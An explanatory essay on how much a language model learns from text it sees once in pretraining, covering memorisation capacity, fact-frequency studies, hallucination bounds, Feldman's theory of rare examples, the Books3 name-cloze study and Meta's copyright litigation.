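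At 2.7 bits per token, the loss of the small Apertus test model, storing a 100,000-token book word for word would take roughly 270,000 bits, or about 34 kilobytes. A larger model would predict the text better and need fewer bits.

| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters for one book | Parameters for a million books | A million books, as a share of Apertus's 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
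| 1 | 270,000 | 270 billion | 386% |
| 2 | 135,000 | 135 billion | 193% |
| 3.6 | 75,000 | 75 billion | 107% |

One book would take up at most four millionths of the model, but a million books would not fit even if it stored nothing else. DeepSeek-AI's largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could hold them in 5 to 17 per cent of its parameters. Facts take less space than wording, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

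Lack of room can't explain why a model fails to store a particular book. At 0.022 nats per token, one exposure to a 100,000-token book gives the model about 3,200 bits, or 1 per cent of what it needs to store the wording. The capacity experiments got high figures because they used far more exposures. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so with a set of 36,000 sequences the model saw each one about 57,000 times. With 8 million sequences, it saw each one about 250 times and stored only a little over half as much as with smaller sets.

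Capacity matters once the corpus exceeds it. In the same study, models trained on small sets of real text stored individual sequences, and models trained on larger sets began to store patterns that many sequences shared. With enough text, the models completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. Developers train large models far beyond that point, where storing details of one book leaves less capacity for patterns that lower the loss on millions of documents.

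### A planted random string

Strings of random characters seem to be an exception. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a translation model trained on data that included a planted random sequence. The model gave the sequence a probability 1,000 times higher than chance after one insertion and had memorised it completely after four.

A model cannot predict a random string from its general knowledge, so the loss is high on every token and the gradient is large. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models memorised strings more easily the more random they were. But a string can become a thousand times more probable and still be very unlikely to be recalled. The chance of guessing nine random digits is one in a billion, and a thousandfold increase raises it only to one in a million.

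The four-insertion result also came from a model very small by current standards. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web addresses that contained random characters. Given the harder of two prompts, the version with 1.5 billion parameters produced every address that had appeared at least 33 times. The version with 345 million parameters produced half of the addresses, and the one with 117 million produced none.

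Banaei and colleagues also inserted artificial text, including random tokens and shuffled words. This text had an average effect of 0.056 nats per token, more than twice that of real documents, but the scores for random tokens varied widely between training runs. An odd catalogue number in a book probably leaves a stronger trace than the prose around it, though the model would rarely be able to reproduce it after one exposure.

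### A very large model

Larger models learn more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than a 1-billion-parameter model did, though models that had already trained for longer did not learn a new fact any faster. In the Pythia family, larger models also forgot less. These results leave open whether a model could be large enough to remember a book after one reading.

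In the Hubble experiment, an eightfold increase in parameters cut the number of copies needed for the same degree of memorisation to about a quarter. If that pattern continued, a model with around 500 billion parameters, trained on the same 500 billion tokens, would memorise a passage from one copy as well as the 8-billion-parameter model did from 16, which left a clear trace but fell well short of reliable recall. But DeepSeek-AI's largest model trained on about 66 times as much text, and in the Hubble experiment a larger corpus weakened the effect of each copy. This forecast rests on only two model sizes, but it suggests that larger corpora have cancelled much of the advantage of larger models.

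Some rare text does survive in much smaller models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* examined sequences that Pythia models had memorised from at most five copies in the corpus. On average, updates from other text had about zero alignment with these sequences, so they did not disturb the memory. For memorised sequences with many copies, the alignment was negative for most of training, meaning that other text kept damaging the memories while new copies repaired them.

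A text seen only once can therefore stay in memory if it is stored where other text does not interfere. How often this happens is unclear, because the researchers picked sequences they knew the models had memorised. Some of these may have had near duplicates that the count missed, like the licences and adverts Bordt and Pawelczyk found. When Wei and colleagues chose passages at random and inserted each once, memorised passages were too rare to show up in the average.

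### A text met late in training

When a text comes at the end of the corpus, little training follows that could overwrite it. In the Hubble experiment, copies concentrated in the last quarter of training had more effect than copies spread throughout. But developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which weakens late exposures.

Banaei and colleagues separated these two effects. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps of their stage reached a peak gain of 0.084 nats per token and kept 21 per cent of it to the end. Those inserted after step 20,000 peaked at 0.022 nats but kept 82 per cent. Both groups ended with a gain of a little under 0.02 nats. The two effects cancelled because the learning rate fell steadily to zero in that stage, and a different schedule would favour either early or late documents.

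Even the peak gain of 0.084 nats per token makes a 50-token passage only about 70 times as likely, which still leaves a passage of ordinary prose practically impossible to reproduce. A text at the very end of the corpus would therefore be weakly encoded too.

### A book that repeats itself

A book with no copies elsewhere may still repeat much of its own content. An author might name the main subject 400 times and restate the thesis in every chapter, but give the date of an event once, in a footnote. Do the 400 mentions count as 400 exposures?

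A name repeated throughout a book probably gets far fewer useful exposures than it has mentions. If it appears about 33 times in a window of 8,000 tokens, the model may predict the first mention poorly, but it can copy the name from earlier in the window after that. The loss on later mentions is close to zero, and so is their contribution to the gradient. A book that fills about a dozen windows therefore gives the name closer to a dozen useful exposures, one for each window. Later mentions can still teach the model something, because each one links the name to a different statement.

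When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers several times, the effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.328 for 16. By that measure, content that recurs a dozen times in the book would leave a trace roughly ten times as strong as a date footnoted once. But their copies were at most a few thousand steps apart on average. If the windows of a book are 75,000 steps apart, most of the gain from each could fade before the next one arrives.

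The date of the fire, by contrast, takes up only a few tokens out of 100,000 and appears in only one window. Many years are plausible, so the model may give the correct one a low probability. Those few tokens can then have a large gradient, but nothing reinforces the date afterwards. Wei and colleagues noticed that their models memorised details of the same biography unequally, with different patterns for occupations, email addresses and identification codes. A model can therefore keep one fact from a document and miss another. After one pass through the county history, it might connect Aldercote with its mill a little more strongly but be hardly any more likely to date the fire to 1803.

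## How often a fact must be stated to be recalled

A model can fail to answer a question about its training text for two reasons. It may have stored too little of the fact, as with a date from a book that appeared only once in training. Or it may have stored the sentence that stated the fact, but in a form it can recall only when prompted with the sentence's own wording. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model might correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but be unable to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?"

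In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could use it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. The fact counted as stored if the model could either continue the passage correctly or answer a direct question about it. To test use, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse, and the model had to answer all four correctly. For example, a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig may not be able to name the band that played its first gig there.

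### Counting the documents behind a question

Nobody can search a corpus for every sentence that states a fact, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The software they used to recognise names and link them to database entries took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora.

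The researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions. A third of them contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. A count of 30 documents therefore means roughly ten statements of the fact, plus any the software missed.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten pretraining documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 were. Accuracy rose steadily, by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents.

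Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, deleted every document relevant to 100 questions from each range of document counts, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents, so those documents had produced the right answers. On questions with few documents, accuracy was poor both times and hardly changed, so those documents had contributed almost nothing. The few right answers probably came from guesses or related text.

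More web text would not have helped much, because a question with many relevant documents in one of the five corpora usually had many in the others, even though the corpora were collected differently. Rank correlations between the corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, and accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek-AI's largest model has. The estimate goes almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they tested and assumes that developers change only model size. Developers have since changed much else, including the amount of training text, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

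### Newer studies of fact frequency

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of count for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose corpus is public. Across all 12 languages, the chance of a right answer rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of documents counted, with a correlation of 0.93.

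They also looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from the ones it didn't, which was 108 for English. This number does not show how many documents a fact needs. The cut-off classified 82 per cent of the English facts correctly, but always predicting recall would have been right for about 80 per cent of them. The set evidently contains few English facts rare enough to test lower counts.

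Models could answer questions about some facts that appeared in few documents in one language, because English pages stated those facts often. Most of these facts involved names, which tend to look similar across languages that share an alphabet. A statement in another language can therefore act as a partial repetition.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines the effects of size and frequency in one curve:

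chance of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α × log P + β × log S + γ

P is the number of parameters, S measures how often the topic appears, and the other three numbers are fitted to test results. The chance is one half when z is zero, so a larger model reaches that point with a rarer topic. As models shrink, they lose the rarest topics first. The study compared existing models without varying their training text, so it can't prove that frequency causes the difference, but Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment supports that explanation.

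Recall seems to depend on how often the training text mentions a subject, as well as how often it states the fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy depended more on how often the training text mentioned the subject under any name than on how often it used the name in the question. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024), He, Wang and Wang further trained existing models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, each in one fixed format. Although their method gave extra exposures to facts that a model found hard, every model learned facts about common subjects better than facts about subjects that hardly appear elsewhere in the database. The models' earlier pretraining on web text, which covers common subjects more fully, may explain part of the gap.

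According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the references a model generates rises with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count and levels off at around a thousand citations. Few specialist monographs are cited that often.

### Obscure questions and current models

Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the Wikipedia facts tested, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

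These figures are too optimistic for a fact in a unique book. Developers favour Wikipedia as training text, and many websites copy or restate it, so even a little-read article probably appears many times in training. The storage test also gives the model about a hundred words of the original article, which can narrow down the answer.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports poorer recall on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters could not answer questions about 67 to 93 per cent of them, depending on the model and the language. For any two models, both lacked 75 to 91 per cent of the facts that at least one lacked. The facts they did know overlapped far less. The models probably lack many of the same facts because their developers draw on much the same web text, which seldom states these facts. Reasoning hardly helped,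 since at least 98.8 per cent of the reasoning tokens that the models produced on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model lacks.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Studies of web text can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording, because a fact that appears in many documents usually appears in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li separated them by writing their own corpus. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. Each person got a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per detail, always in that order. Software wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates, producing sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

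Researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. The training data included biographies of this second group but no questions about them.

With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. It did better on birth dates, at 33 per cent, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, or almost 7,000 for each person, still failed even after going through the biographies 1,350 times.

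Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the text and kept the facts the same.

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, usual order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, usual order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, usual order, with questions about half of the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

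To explain the difference, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed after the person's name identified the employer only about as often as guessing would. Accuracy stayed at that level until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had learned which employer follows a particular birth date, city, university and subject, but had not linked the employer to the name. A question includes the name without those other details, so it lacked the information the model needed to recall the employer.

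In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the probe could recover nearly all six details as soon as the name had appeared. When the order and wording change, only the name always comes before the employer, so the model must associate the two to predict the employer in every version.

The benefit can also spread from one group of people to another. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data with five varied biographies each, as celebrities might have. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies were unchanged, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, even though the fine-tuning used only questions about the celebrities. The models had apparently learned to attach details to names, and did so for the original people too. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies.

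These experiments show how a model stores thoroughly memorised text, but not how many times a fact must be stated to be recalled, because training repeated every biography hundreds of times and the text was far more regular than a real book. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies on the grounds that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large ones do. Results from the Hubble models are consistent with this, since they recalled biographies from a name alone better after training on reworded versions than after training on exact copies.

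### News stories and fact sheets

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested variety with more natural text. They had GPT-4o invent events, with people and places, and write each one up as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, company documents and blog posts. It also produced a structured fact sheet for each event. They discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the text. Then they trained existing Llama and Gemma base models further, on batches of 5 per cent invented text and 95 per cent ordinary web text.

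Training on the varied documents improved the models' multiple-choice answers the most, and training on the fact sheets improved them the least, even though the loss on the fact sheets fell almost to zero. Models can easily memorise a compact list of facts but apparently have trouble using it.

Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The set of fact sheets was much smaller than the set of documents, so training repeated each sheet more often, and the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. The models also improved almost as much on questions about invented events they had never trained on as on questions about events they had trained on. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the style of the invented documents, or from overlap between them.

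### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

When a model can't recall a fact, it often makes one up. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), this is more likely the rarer a concept is in the model's pretraining data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model must make such errors even if it remembers every fact in its training data. Their proof extends one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

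They begin by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real text does, which would only add to the model's own.

They also assume that the facts have no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If someone's birthday is missing from the corpus, all 365 dates are equally likely.

The next assumption is that the base model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. Pretraining encourages this because it tends to raise or lower a whole group of probabilities by the same factor when doing so would reduce the loss.

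The last step estimates how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose it contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's.

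A calibrated model writes about the same mix of people as its source, so about 20 per cent of its birthday statements concern people whose birthday it has never met. It gets one in 365 of those right by luck, so about 20 per cent of all its birthday statements are wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

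W is the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364, and N is the number of statements. In the example, the corrections for W and N are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model makes errors at least 18 per cent of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the correction for N would be 90 points and the theorem would give no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent in this example, so the minimum can't be much higher than 18 per cent.

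The 2023 proof describes a method that memorises every fact in the corpus, including singletons, the facts that appear only once. Its errors all concern facts missing from the corpus, so the theorem does not imply that models forget singletons. The number of singletons matters in the argument because it indicates how many facts are missing. Actual models also fail to recall many singletons, which adds to their errors.

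*Innovation* (2026) measures how often a model makes statements that are not in its corpus, and shows that nearly all of them must be false when few of the possible statements are true. For example, if the corpus lacks the birthdays of a million people, there are 365 million possible statements about their birthdays, of which a million are true. With 95 per cent probability, at least 94 per cent of the model's new statements about these birthdays are false.

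### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up. A base model that did this would not be calibrated, and its loss would be higher, because such responses are much rarer in its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors inevitable only for base models.

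Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. They suggest that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer would lose three points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 75 per cent sure.

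The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not change it. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm had removed the questions that most models could answer, so the improvement is larger than the scores suggest.

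The test also measures guessing. A model's guessing rate is the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering only in part. Among the leading models, the rate is 4 per cent for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it gets 12 per cent of all questions wrong and declines or only partly answers another 9 per cent, so its rate is about 57 per cent.

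A low guessing rate is not evidence that a model knows the facts. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8 per cent, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

### A book that is the only source of its facts

A fact in a unique book is at a disadvantage because it appears in training about once and usually in one wording. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, deleting the few documents that supported a rare fact barely changed the answers. The county history dates the Aldercote fire in a single sentence. Repeating that sentence many more times in training would help a model complete it, but the model might recall the date only after the sentence's wording about the mill and the harvest fair. A user who asked when Aldercote's mill burned down might still get no useful answer.

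The model is more likely to recall a claim that the author restates in every chapter, because the restatements supply some of the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li had to add. Facts about a well-known person or place are also easier to recall, because the model has already learned much that relates to them. The celebrity result suggests that the same might be true of facts about an obscure town if the corpus contains many varied accounts of other towns. But that result came from biographies repeated hundreds of times in training, and nobody has shown that it holds for a text used once.

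For most of the rest, the model will decline to answer or produce a plausible date, depending on how its developers trained it after pretraining. Its weak memory of the correct date is unlikely to show in the answer. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens, which can include the right answer when the fact is rare. If "1803" has a probability of 0.11 per cent, such a method may never output it.

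Good-Turing reasoning also applies to a collection of such books. If a developer buys a thousand local histories and almost every fact in them is new to the corpus, most local history is probably still missing from it. A book about one town supplies few of the missing facts about other towns.

Models answer questions about rare facts much better when the prompt contains the supporting text. When Kandpal and colleagues added the relevant Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt, the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the corpus.

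## What a unique book adds to a model

A model that has trained on a book once can rarely answer a question from it, but developers still buy unusual books in large numbers. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Each further copy of a text teaches a model less than the copy before.
2. Every developer already has the open web, so more web text gives none of them an advantage.
3. A book that nobody has scanned contains material that no other text in the corpus has.
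4. A model learns something from a text even if it trains on the text only once.

If all of these premises hold, a developer with a budget for text should spend it on unique books. Each premise is partly true. The argument also depends on people wanting what the model learns from those books, which usually goes unstated.

### How far the premises hold

Extra copies teach a model less once a corpus contains many of them. Accuracy on a question rises by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, so going from 10,000 to 10,001 changes almost nothing. This doesn't hold when there are only a few copies. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, each extra copy added nearly as much as the first. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to prefer a unique book to the thousandth copy of a press release, but not a reason to train once on two unique books instead of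 twice on one.

Most developers start from the same web text. About two-thirds of the training text for Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models came from Common Crawl, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). The court issued the order in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by thirteen authors over Meta's use of their books.

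But developers also have pirated books in common. Anthropic and Meta both downloaded them from pirate libraries. Meta first downloaded LibGen, one of the largest, in October 2022 to find out whether such books were worth licensing. In spring 2023 it decided to train on the pirated copies, then confirmed that LibGen held most of the titles that certain publishers could license, and dropped the licensing talks. A book gives a developer an advantage over others only if it is missing from both the web and the pirate libraries.

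An unscanned book usually has unique wording, but other documents may state some of its facts. Unique text can also be low quality, like a page of random characters.

Users may also rarely ask about a fact that only one book records, since few people have had a reason to write it down. Academic monographs are more likely than local histories to contain facts that users ask about. Specialists need the material in monographs, and it is scarce on the open web largely because publishers charge for access.

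A model learns something from reading a document once, but usually far too little to answer questions about it.

### Feldman's theory of rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman gave a mathematical reason for storing examples that occur only once. He wanted to explain why accurate image classifiers fit almost every example in their training data, including the odd ones, although textbooks had long warned against this.

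Feldman's model has many kinds of cases, a few common and most rare. In a collection of animal photographs, a dog seen from the side might be a common kind and a dog seen from above in snow a rare one. In the simplest version, knowing the right answer for one kind doesn't help with any other. The learner trains on some random examples and is then tested on new ones from the same source.

When a kind of example appears exactly once in training, the learner can't tell whether it is an outlier that will never come up again or one of thousands of rare kinds that will each come up now and then. Storing the answer loses nothing if the kind never returns, and lets the learner get it right if it does. The learner should therefore store every such example, even though many will turn out to be useless.

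In a simple example, ten common kinds of case each make up 5 per cent of the total, and 5,000 rare kinds each make up 0.01 per cent, so each group accounts for half of all cases. In a training set of 1,000 examples, each common kind appears about 50 times. Only about 476 of the rare kinds appear, 452 of them exactly once.

- A learner that stores everything answers 50 + (476 × 0.01) = 54.8 per cent of new cases correctly, ignoring lucky guesses.
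- A learner that ignores whatever it has seen only once answers 50 + (24 × 0.01) = 50.2 per cent correctly.

One stored example is worth a hundredth of a percentage point, and the 452 together are worth 4.5 points. Feldman's theorem generalises the sum:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in training, which is 0.01 per cent in the example. If a source has a long tail of rare kinds, many kinds appear only once and τ is large enough for the total to matter.

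Feldman also gave a testable definition of memorisation. A learner has memorised an example to the extent that adding it to the rest of the training data makes the learner more likely to get it right. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), he and Chiyuan Zhang found that a network labelled many images in standard collections correctly only if it had trained on those same images. Training on some of these images also helped the network label similar unusual images it had not trained on.

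The theory carries over to language models only in part. Text has a long tail, and facts such as birthdays fit Feldman's assumption that one answer reveals nothing about another. But his learner can store an example after seeing it once and has unlimited memory. A language model takes one small training step per batch and mostly fails to store an example it sees once. The theory therefore describes what a language model loses by forgetting rare text, but doesn't estimate what it gains by training on that text once. In Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, removing the few documents behind a rare fact hardly changed the answers, which fits this reading.

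Feldman also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training examples. This roughly holds for a model's loss on held-out text, but not for users' questions. If a developer buys a thousand local histories, its users do not start asking more questions about local history. The value of a stored fact depends on how often people ask for it, which can't be learned from counting documents.

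### A test on 12,916 books

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) measured how access to a book affects commercial models. They used Books3, a collection of pirated books, and the name-cloze test, in which a model fills in a missing name.

Books3 came from the pirate library Bibliotik, whose users may have favoured popular books. A model can learn about popular books from many other sources, so Jia and Nagaraj could not simply compare books inside Books3 with books outside it. They needed something that affected whether a book was in Books3 but had nothing to do with the book itself, and they chose its year of publication. Almost 14 per cent of Books3 dates from 2013 and 2014 alone, and very little from after 2020, presumably because Bibliotik was most active in the early 2010s.

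Publication year serves here as what economists call an instrument. The first stage of the calculation predicts from a book's publication year how likely it is to be in Books3. According to the fitted line, a book from a year that supplied 7 per cent of the collection was about 46 percentage points more likely to be in it than a book from a year that supplied 1 per cent. The second stage relates models' accuracy to this predicted chance instead of to whether the book is actually in Books3, so a book's own popularity should no longer distort the result.

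Jia and Nagaraj collected 794,081 titles from ISBNdb, matched 518,684 of them to Goodreads and obtained the full text of 16,161 from LibGen. After further losses, the sample contained 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3. Half of the books had nine Goodreads reviews or fewer, and about 70 per cent of the books with a known genre were nonfiction. The researchers took up to 100 passages from each book, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing exactly one name, then removed the name and had six models fill it in.

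| Model | Average accuracy | Gain if the book is in Books3, in percentage points | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 0.1 | None detectable |

The relative gains look large because the averages are low. When a book was in Books3, a GPT model got two or three more names right per hundred passages. The gains for Claude and Gemini are only about twice their standard errors, so their exact size is uncertain.

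Jia and Nagaraj then divided the books into four groups by number of reviews. The gain was larger for books with few reviews than for popular ones. Their explanation is that the corpus probably contains summaries, reviews and quotations of a popular book, so the full text adds little, whereas for an obscure book the full text may be the only source. This is the most direct evidence that a model learns more from text with no equivalent elsewhere.

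For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of access to the full text on the models' scores was negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling. The instrument may explain it. Many of the most famous books are from older years that supplied few titles to Books3, but the web is full of copies and quotations of them. The method would then attribute their high scores to their absence from Books3.

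### Two weaknesses in the comparison

The method works only if publication year affects accuracy only through Books3. Another of Jia and Nagaraj's calculations casts doubt on this. They compared books from 2011 to 2020 with all other books, whether or not they were in Books3. Since Books3 included only some of the books from that decade, the accuracy gap between the two groups should be smaller than the effect of being in the collection. It was larger for all six models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap was 3.1 points, against an estimated effect of 1.3.

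Something else about books from that decade therefore seems to raise accuracy. People may have written more about them online, or other pirate collections may have held more of them. The GPT estimates are less doubtful because their two figures are close (3.1 and 2.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo). Adjusting for the number and average score of readers' ratings hardly changed any of the results, but those are rough measures of how much text about a book is online.

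Every book in the comparison group came from LibGen, because Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text to make the passages. A developer that trained on LibGen may have trained on both groups, and its model would then show little difference between them however much it had learned from the books. Meta and Anthropic took books from pirate libraries, which could explain why Llama and Claude had higher average scores than the GPT models but smaller gains. If so, the figures for Llama and Claude understate how much a model gains from access to a book.

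A gain of two or three names per hundred is plausible even for books that a model trained on about once, because a name can recur in every window of a book. Nobody outside the companies knows how many times they trained on each title, so some books may also have been repeated.

### Does recalling a name show ability?

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag accepts that Jia and Nagaraj detected a real effect but objects to their calling it "performance". *Speak, Memory* used the same test to detect memorisation, and Sag argues that relabelling it does not make it a test of general ability. The test asks a model to recall a missing name, a narrow skill that depends heavily on having trained on the source. People use language models to summarise, translate, draft and reason, and a model that has memorised passages from Books3 need not be better at any of these.

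Even if publication year is an instrument that perfectly isolates the effect of Books3, the measured effect is still only on name cloze scores. Sag concedes that the score reflects ability a little, since predicting a missing name is close to what pretraining rewards in general. But he expects lawyers and policymakers to read the claim in the paper's abstract and miss the caveats further down.

Sag is right about general ability. Jia and Nagaraj themselves describe the test as relatively narrow, and their results don't show that pirated books made the models 20 per cent better. The objection has less force against the argument for unique text, because developers would buy an obscure monograph partly so that the model knows what it says, and recall is a relevant measure of that.

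The extra two or three names per hundred probably overstate how often a user would get a better answer, because name cloze gives the model some of the book's own wording, which a user's question normally lacks.

Jia and Nagaraj also write that their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on a model, but the results do so only for questions about that source. Training on a book can improve a model's answers about that book without changing its score on anything else.

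### What one book does to a benchmark score

In a court reply brief, Meta (2025) argued that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model's performance. The argument supported its fair use defence, which depends partly on whether the copying harmed the market for the work. The authors suing Meta said it had deprived them of licence fees, and Meta answered that no market in such licences could form because each book contributes so little.

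The figure most often cited for this argument comes from a Vanity Fair article, *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025). The article quotes an expert witness for Meta, who said that a single book in pretraining changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". The passage of Meta's brief on this point cites its expert Ungar but gives no percentage.

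The 0.06 per cent figure is best understood as the limit of what the test could detect, because benchmarks are too imprecise to measure changes this small. BoolQ, a common benchmark, has 15,942 yes-or-no questions. If a model answers 80 per cent of them correctly, chance alone makes its score uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, five times the reported change. Two training runs on the same text can also produce slightly different scores. And if each of the 196,000 books in Books3 raised a score by 0.06 per cent, the whole collection would multiply it more than a hundredfold. The true average contribution must be far smaller, and an experiment on one book can't measure it.

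Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the value of training data, adds that the figure for a single book matters only if each author bargains alone. A test that removes only one book measures its value to a developer that already has all the others. Vincent would measure the value of larger groups, such as a publisher's list or a whole sector, because groups of that size can negotiate.

Meta won this part of the case. The judge, Vince Chhabria, held that the authors had no legal right to a market in training licences, so he did not need to decide what a licence for one book would be worth. But he described books as "especially valuable training data" and reasoned that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. Meta's staff had written that books were the best resource they could think of, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

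### What a collection adds

The same lawsuit revealed tests of whole collections. According to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article, Meta replaced part of its training text with books from LibGen, retrained a Llama model and compared the scores. Adding or removing a component to see what it contributes is called ablation.

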